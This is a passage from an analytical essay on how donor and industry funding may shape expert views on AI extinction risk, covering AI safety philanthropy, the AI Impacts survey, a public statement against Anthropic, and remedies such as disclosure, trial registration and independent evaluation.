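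The fund's advisory process also creates conflicts of interest. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants, and it has named four. At least three of the four, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, received grants from the fund that year. The panel has no power to decide on grants, but its members can comment on groups that compete with them for money.

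In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards catastrophe and away from present harms. Such funding could change what policy makers believe experts think, but it is not obvious how it would change the experts' own views.

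### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

The same concerns apply to the surveys by AI Impacts, the source of the much-quoted 5 percent figure for the risk of extinction. According to Scientific American, its funders have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended further grants to AI Impacts of $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Moskovitz.

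Dietterich objected to the survey partly because some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main conferences on AI ethics.

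Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people think.

Dietterich's objection applies to only part of the survey, because the question behind the 5 percent figure didn't ask respondents to assume that such a machine would exist. Mitchell's objection is harder to dismiss, because people who study AI's present harms might well have given different answers. Van Erven's seems right too, but it concerns how much the answers mean and would apply no matter who funded the survey.

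None of the critics offers evidence that a funder wrote or approved a question. Industrial selection doesn't require that, because a funder could support a team that already wanted to ask about extinction. AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016, and donors with other worries might have paid for a different series. The best test would give a random half of the respondents questions written by somebody like Dietterich. AI Impacts did vary its wording at random, but every version mentioned extinction, so the variation can't show how much the general framing matters.

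### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. According to the company's announcement, the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now Macroscopic. People or organisations behind four of the funders on Manifund's list were therefore among Anthropic's first investors.

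A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would lose money if governments stopped the company from building more powerful models. That donor has a reason to prefer research the company accepts, such as testing its models, to campaigns against it. This bias works against the one that critics of the AI Impacts surveys fear, though a donor could want researchers to take extinction seriously and still prefer that they not blame a particular company for the risk.

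The grants give only weak support to the suspicion that donors' shares influence their giving. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.0 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Investors who mainly wanted to protect their shares would be unlikely to fund that. The two grants make up less than 0.1 percent of the giving Manifund expects this year, so shares could still affect how donors divide their money. But campaigns are cheaper than laboratories, and a donor with no shares might divide the money in much the same way.

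Some funders have tried to remove the conflict of interest. Coefficient said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their AI policy funding independent. The rule leaves open what the donors own personally. The Astralis Foundation goes further in one respect by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees.

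Other funders can't avoid the conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's work on AI safety. If Anthropic's founders and staff become the main donors to the field, many of the researchers who judge whether Anthropic is safe will depend on people whose wealth came from it. Those donors would have less at stake after selling their shares, but they would probably still think well of a company they had built.

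### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve itself, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

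Several people who take these donors' money signed the statement, which one wouldn't expect if the donors' shares had silenced the field. The strongest evidence is the signature of Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient in 2026 and had by far the most to lose. The chief executive of PauseAI Global also signed, as did the heads of two smaller groups that Tallinn funds, the French safety centre CeSIA and Humans in Control.

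The organiser's funding is less informative. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the centre joined a coalition, but the centre's newsletter says it led the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to the centre. More money followed in April 2023, and in October Open Philanthropy (2023) gave it a final $1.87 million, meant to last about a year. In 2026 Tallinn gave it $135,000 plus $357,000 in matching funds. The centre was therefore attacking Anthropic while taking money from Tallinn, an early investor in the company, but it no longer had a large grant from Coefficient to lose.

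None of the roughly 90 signers first named on the website gave an affiliation with METR, Apollo Research or FAR.AI, which also receive money from these donors. Their staff may have signed later or disagreed with the statement. METR and Apollo also test companies' models and need the companies to cooperate, which would be a reason for caution even if no donor owned shares.

Some signers have the opposite interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes models that anyone can download. The statement gives signers' affiliations but not their funding, so readers would have to look up these ties themselves.

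The signers also disagree about existential risk. They include Dietterich and the founder of a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. The statement is good evidence that people with safety funding can attack Anthropic in public, but it doesn't show that all 1,000 signers expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

### How well the usual replies work

Donors didn't create the belief that AI is dangerous. People who work on AI safety often answer suspicions about their funding by saying that they were worried before there was money in it, and the history supports them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics regarded such concerns as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

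But this reply doesn't answer the argument about selection, which assumes that people held their views before anyone funded them, as Morganroth did. The reply also applies to a shrinking share of the field. If a field grows from 100 people to 2,000 while donors pay for its training, at most 5 percent of its members joined before the money arrived.

Many safety researchers could earn more elsewhere. An average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. People who wanted only money would rarely make such choices, so this is strong evidence against the claim that their opinions are bought.

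The pay gap is weaker evidence against self-deception, because people also value their friends, their standing and the sense that their work matters. Some of the work is also well paid. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process recently advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000. The pay gap also has no bearing on selection, which works equally well on people who would do the job for free.

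The most relevant reply is that funders have paid for arguments against their own views. One such argument is the essay by Grace, whose organisation they support. Coefficient pays for the publication that criticised the field's insularity, and Open Philanthropy has offered prizes to people who could change its mind. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assessors on a separate "fairness" track recommended $8.0 million of the $63.1 million in the main 2026 round. As far as is publicly known, the tobacco companies' research programme never paid for anything comparable.

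Essays and prizes don't train students, so to offset selection, donors would have to give steady support to research groups that think the risk is small, and let them hire and teach on the same terms as other groups. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants are for general support, so its grant list doesn't show whether any such group received one. A fairness track wouldn't replace this support, because someone can care about discrimination and also think that AI might kill everyone.

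Coefficient itself wants the field to have more donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* explains that new donors could back organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. More donors would also make researchers less dependent on one couple's money, and a group that lost one grant could apply elsewhere. But if the new donors shared the old ones' beliefs and relied on the same evaluators, they would mostly select the same people.

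## Which remedies work

Most remedies, including bringing in new donors, block some of the ways money influences experts and leave others open. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies, mostly in medicine.

### Telling readers about the money

Disclosure means publicly stating a researcher's funding, employment or other ties. It should help against bought opinions and self-deception, because readers who know about a tie can trust the researcher less, but it can't help against selective sharing, because the scientists who did the work may have no ties to declare.

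*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment. In it, 147 students played a game with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. Advisers also recorded private estimates, with a reward for accuracy.

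| Advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion | Average excess over adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers with a reason to exaggerate did so about twice as much when estimators knew of that reason. Cain suggests that advisers may have raised their suggestions because they expected estimators to discount them, or may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest would have had to subtract about $4 more from the suggestions to do as well as those who didn't. They did subtract a little more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their guesses were less accurate.

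People also find it hard to ignore a number they know is unreliable. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some first read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to guess too high. The figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

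Later experiments by other researchers, however, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish bad advice, or when advisers had a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. In another, a client who chose to punish a bad adviser always succeeded. Outside the laboratory, biased experts can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed their own advice.

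Disclosure worked best when clients could catch advisers lying. Cain draws this distinction in defense of earlier work, but it matters for AI risk because nobody can prove that an expert is lying by putting the chance of extinction at 1 percent, or at 20 percent. Disclosure may therefore work poorly on this question.

Unlike private advice, research papers are often read by other experts. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's quality and stated funder. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors recognised the better trials, and they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that Dutch psychiatrists, by contrast, found an invented trial about equally credible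 whether or not its summary disclosed company funding. Psychiatrists who took company money or met drug company representatives found the trial more credible than other psychiatrists did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that readers are rational to discount funded research somewhat, because they can't see data that a company withheld, but that the right amount is unclear. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) provides an estimate for psychiatric drugs by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded,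 but in one of three trials with other funders. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. A reader could therefore cut a sponsored drug's measured advantage by about a third, since $0.49/1.49 \approx 0.33$. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for research on AI.

Readers may also not learn of an author's financial tie when others cite the work. Stucke and Bentley, writing for ProMarket, argue that later papers tend to cite recent work instead of the original, so a biased idea can reach readers through researchers who have nothing to disclose. In their legal example, more than 400 American court decisions cited the "consumer welfare" standard in competition law, but only 16 of those cited Robert Bork's book, from which the Supreme Court took it. The judges had a good reason to cite the Supreme Court instead, so the figures show how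 later citations can omit the original source, but not that anyone was misled. On AI risk, many people repeat the 5 percent figure for extinction without saying who ran the survey.

The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) for NeurIPS, an AI conference, requires authors, reviewers and chairs to keep an up-to-date profile of their publications and affiliations, which the conference uses to identify conflicts of interest. This mainly helps keep people from reviewing their colleagues' papers. The conference's template also asks authors to state their funding and competing interests, but only in the final version, so reviewers decide whether to accept a paper without seeing who funded it.

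Many journals have disclosure policies too, but social media researchers have often ignored them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask about ties several times during submission, share a database of them, and retract papers whose authors hide them. These measures would make disclosure more complete, but readers still wouldn't know how much to discount a paper. The measures also wouldn't address industrial selection, because a researcher who got a grant for holding convenient views can disclose it in full.

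### Registering studies in advance

Registration means publicly recording a study's design and main outcome before it begins. It makes biased production harder, because outsiders can see that a study exists even if its sponsor never publishes the results. It also limits self-deception, because researchers can't measure ten things and later call the most favourable one the main outcome.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, and only one found harm, the trial that exposed the dangerous heart-rhythm drugs. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 percent) found a benefit. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and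 none of the earlier ones.

The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other results. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure that wasn't the main outcome. If researchers had been able to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 trials could have reported success, depending on how many of the 12 also succeeded on the main outcome. That would be 48 to 56 percent, about the same share as before 2000.

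Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Every trial after 2000 was registered, so there were no unregistered ones from the same period to compare them with. Reassuringly, though, nearly all of the 23 later trials that received money or drugs from companies still found no benefit.

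Other evidence is mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones, though only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference among trials of new cancer drugs. Registered trials of these drugs were, if anything, slightly more likely to favour them, perhaps because companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

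Oostrom's study is more directly about money. When she added unpublished trials to the data, most of the sponsor's advantage disappeared, which suggests that companies got their favourable record mainly by leaving bad results unpublished. The advantage also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. Other rules and habits changed at about the same time, so registration may explain only part of the decline. Registration also doesn't guarantee publication, since only about a quarter of registered trials report their results.

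Weatherall and colleagues' model of biased production shows why that last step matters. In the worked example, the company ran five small studies and published only the unfavourable ones, which together contained about four more failures than successes. All five together contained about five more successes than failures, so if the company had to publish them all, it would be paying for evidence that helped its opponents.

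This protection depends on nobody knowing the results when a study is registered. A drug company has to recruit patients before it can see how they respond, but a technology company already has its users' data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that such a company could analyse the data privately before inviting academics to register a study. It could even use a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the study finds.

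Suppose that a test of a product gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If a company registers one test and the product passes, a reader who began with a credence of 0.5 that the product is safe should move to 0.80. Now suppose the company privately runs five independent versions of the test and announces one that the product passed. A safe product would pass at least one of the five almost every time. A harmful one would do so with probability

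$$1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67,$$

so the reader should move only to $1/(1+0.67) \approx 0.60$. The trouble is that the public record of the study would look the same in both cases.

AI developers can rerun a test on a model much more cheaply than a drug company can rerun a trial, so registration alone would be weak protection. Developers would also have to disclose how many versions they tried, or let somebody else run a test that the developers had never seen. Epoch tried to make the second option possible by withholding 50 of its mathematics problems from OpenAI.

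Registration can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage. They often have to reanalyse old data because companies won't give them new data, and some advocates of registration think it is unsuitable for data that already exist. If journals treated all unregistered work as merely exploratory, they would penalise these researchers for the companies' refusal to share data.

### Public money and who receives it

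In Holman and Bruner's model of the heart-drug case, independent funding made the problem of industrial selection worse when the public funder simply rewarded productive people. Such funding seems the obvious remedy because it would give researchers whom companies ignore another source of money.

In the model, researchers run between 50 and 100 trials per round, and the public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75. About half of the researchers qualify without company money. A company grant pays for 20 extra trials, so recipients qualify if they would have run more than 55 without it, and about 90 percent do. The agency's support then increases their capacity further, which lets them train even more of the newcomers. In the real heart-drug case, many of the company-funded researchers also had government grants.

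The agency did much better when it excluded company-funded trials. About half of each group then qualified, and the simulated field became considerably more likely to reach the right answer.

Holman and Bruner recommend that funding agencies ignore company-funded research when they judge applicants, but no agency seems to have tried this. It would be hard to do, because the agency would need to know which work a company had paid for and would have to ignore some excellent research. Applicants whose best work needed a company's computers could fairly complain. In AI safety research, the reason for the rule also applies to philanthropic money, since a government that judged applicants by their publications would tend to reward people whom Coefficient Giving had already supported, and so increase the effect of the donors' choices.

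The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, uses an industry's money without letting the industry choose the research. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of motor vehicles have each paid roughly half of its costs. One committee of outside scientists chooses the studies, and another, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not its sponsors like them.

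The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. Researchers at Harvard didn't want to hand their data to their opponents, so the institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse it. The Harvard study had found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the dirtiest of six cities than in the cleanest, after allowing for differences such as smoking. The new team found 28 percent. The car industry had thus helped pay for a result that supported stricter pollution rules, something Ethyl never did in forty years of funding Kehoe's laboratory. This is only one case, and a regulator paid as much towards the institute as the industry did, so the arrangement may not work everywhere.

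AI has no close equivalent. The AI Safety Fund pools money from companies and philanthropists, but no regulator pays half. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute employ their own researchers and don't depend on company fees, but their access to unreleased models has mostly depended on the companies' consent. A company that disliked the results could become less cooperative. Public money is also scarce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. That total equals 0.6 percent of the $43.8 billion Meta spent on research and development in 2024, though most of Meta's spending went to building products.

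### Learning whom to trust

If nobody can stop a company from producing biased results, readers might learn to ignore those results. Holman and Bruner tested this idea in a second version of their model of doctors and an intransigent drug company. Each doctor compares every report with what they already believe, then lowers their trust in its source if the result would be surprising by the usual statistical standard and raises it otherwise.

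Letting doctors choose whom to trust helped a great deal. When the company inflated its drug's success rate by 8 percentage points, doctors who couldn't choose almost never prescribed the better drug, while those who could choose prescribed it 80 percent of the time. In many runs, they all ended up ignoring the company and trusting each other about equally.

Large biases were easier to resist than small ones. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that a drug works half of the time. A report on 50 patients surprises the doctor only if its success rate is off by about 14 points, and a report on 500 patients only if it is off by about 4. A company that inflates its results by 3 points would usually escape notice either way, and the doctor would come to trust it more, so the company's best strategy is to exaggerate slightly and often.

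The rule is also weak because doctors judge a source by their own beliefs. Some of the simulated doctors kept listening to the company because it had already shaped what they expected to see, so its results looked normal to them. On AI risk, each side could use the same rule to stop listening to the other, and both would feel that they were being careful. It would be safer to judge sources by predictions that can be checked, such as what AI systems will be able to do in a year. A good record on those predictions is still only indirect evidence about extinction.

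Institutions could give company-funded research less weight on everybody's behalf. Holman and Bruner mention a review of 56 company-funded trials of arthritis drugs, all of which found the funder's drug at least as good as its rival. NICE, which advises Britain's health service on treatments, considered giving such studies less weight but decided against it. A blanket discount would undervalue good work, since some of the best research on a product, such as Exxon's climate projections, comes from the company that makes it.

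### Access to data and freedom to speak

The remedies so far assume that outsiders can study the question. When a company controls the data, only rules about access to that data are likely to help much.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes furthest, by setting up a way for researchers to demand data from the largest online platforms and search engines, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues say it is not yet clear how well this will work. They would add secure facilities, like those where researchers use American census records, so that outsiders could analyse private data without copying it. Independent boards, not the companies, would decide who gets in.

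They also suggest that governments make companies release internal research after a delay. If that discouraged companies from doing the research, a weaker rule could require them to disclose only that an experiment took place. Outsiders would then at least know how much they weren't seeing. None of these measures would automatically apply to AI developers, because the European law covers platforms and search engines and wasn't written for training data or internal safety tests.

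Access is of limited use if companies can punish people for what they do with it. Facebook threatened legal action against New York University researchers who collected data on its advertisements, and Elon Musk's X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform.

Employees can reveal information that outsiders don't know to ask for. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The dispute became public only because of the leak.

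AI employees have somewhat more protection than they had when OpenAI could threaten to take back its staff's shares. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but it is too early to know whether the law has led anyone to speak up. Whistleblowers are an unreliable source of evidence because they come forward only when something has upset them, and they may know only some of the facts. They are mainly useful for showing investigators where to look.

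Outside evaluators can protect their independence by refusing payment from the companies whose models they test. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the financial incentive to offer an easy test, which was the main worry about the audits in the bill that Anthropic circulated. But evaluators still need to stay on good terms with companies, which can refuse them access next time. Combining the refusal of fees with a legal right of access would therefore work better than either measure alone.

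### Panels, forecasters and prizes

An expert panel can make it harder to misrepresent what a field believes, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has for climate science. How well a panel works depends on who sits on it. Luther Terry's committee on smoking excluded anyone with a declared position, and it seems to have helped persuade the public. The committee on airborne lead, however, relied partly on a DuPont scientist and missed the danger.

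The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and have to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can come from any one organisation, so a single company could supply at most 5 percent of the panel. The limit does less to restrict influence through grants, since members from ten different universities could all have the same funder.

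The International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments support, has a different weakness by Terry's standard, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has taken one of the best-known positions in the debate. Terry could find respected doctors who had never said anything about tobacco, but a panel of AI experts with no stated view of AI risk would leave out most of the people who have studied it. For AI, it is probably better to include prominent people from both sides and publish their disagreements.

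Even a few independent voices can reduce conformity. Stucke and Bentley cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person broke with the group, conformity fell by as much as 85 percent. But Asch's participants could see the right answer, which nobody can do with the risk of extinction.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has funded, organised one on AI and published the results in 2024. Among the 22 participants, those worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

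The participants also looked for questions, to be settled before 2030, whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point. This is disappointing if the aim was agreement, but it suggests that the groups weren't simply unaware of each other's arguments. The questions also give outsiders something to check, because people who have said in advance what would change their minds will find it harder to explain the evidence away later. The method is therefore a partial remedy for self-deception, though it can't correct for a biased choice of participants.

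A funder can offer prizes for challenges to its own beliefs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on AI. It gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which skilled forecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than specialists did, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views. Paying for such a challenge is better than ignoring it. But the funder judged its own contest, and its spending has since grown. The essays may have been unconvincing, or people who have built an organisation around a belief may be hard to convince, and the outcome of a prize doesn't show which.

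### Checking a claim about AI risk

Readers can't impose any of these remedies, but they can ask who gains if people believe a claim, what its authors left out, and whether those authors would have published the opposite result.

According to the AI Impacts survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something comparable, at 5 percent or more.

People who work on AI safety gain if others believe the survey's figure, as do donors who want the danger taken seriously, some of whom funded AI Impacts. AI companies could lose, because the figure strengthens the case for regulation, but they might also gain if warnings about AI advertise their products. These interests are a reason to examine the survey more closely, but not to reject it.

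The figure doesn't reflect, among other things, the views of most of the people invited to respond, the views of AI ethics researchers, or any account of how extinction would happen. People who quote it also tend to leave out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. That omission matters most because the finding bears on whether the answers are worth anything as forecasts.

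AI Impacts would probably have published its survey even if the median had been 0.1 percent. It could hardly have hidden a survey that thousands of researchers had answered, and it couldn't cheaply repeat the survey until it got an answer it liked. But with a median that low, companies would have quoted the survey more and AI safety campaigners less.

The figure therefore seems to reflect accurately what respondents wrote, and the funding gives little reason to doubt it. But it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, and would be equally weak if a government or an AI company had paid for the survey. A company's announcement that its model passed a safety test is usually weaker on the third question, because outsiders seldom know how many tests the company ran.
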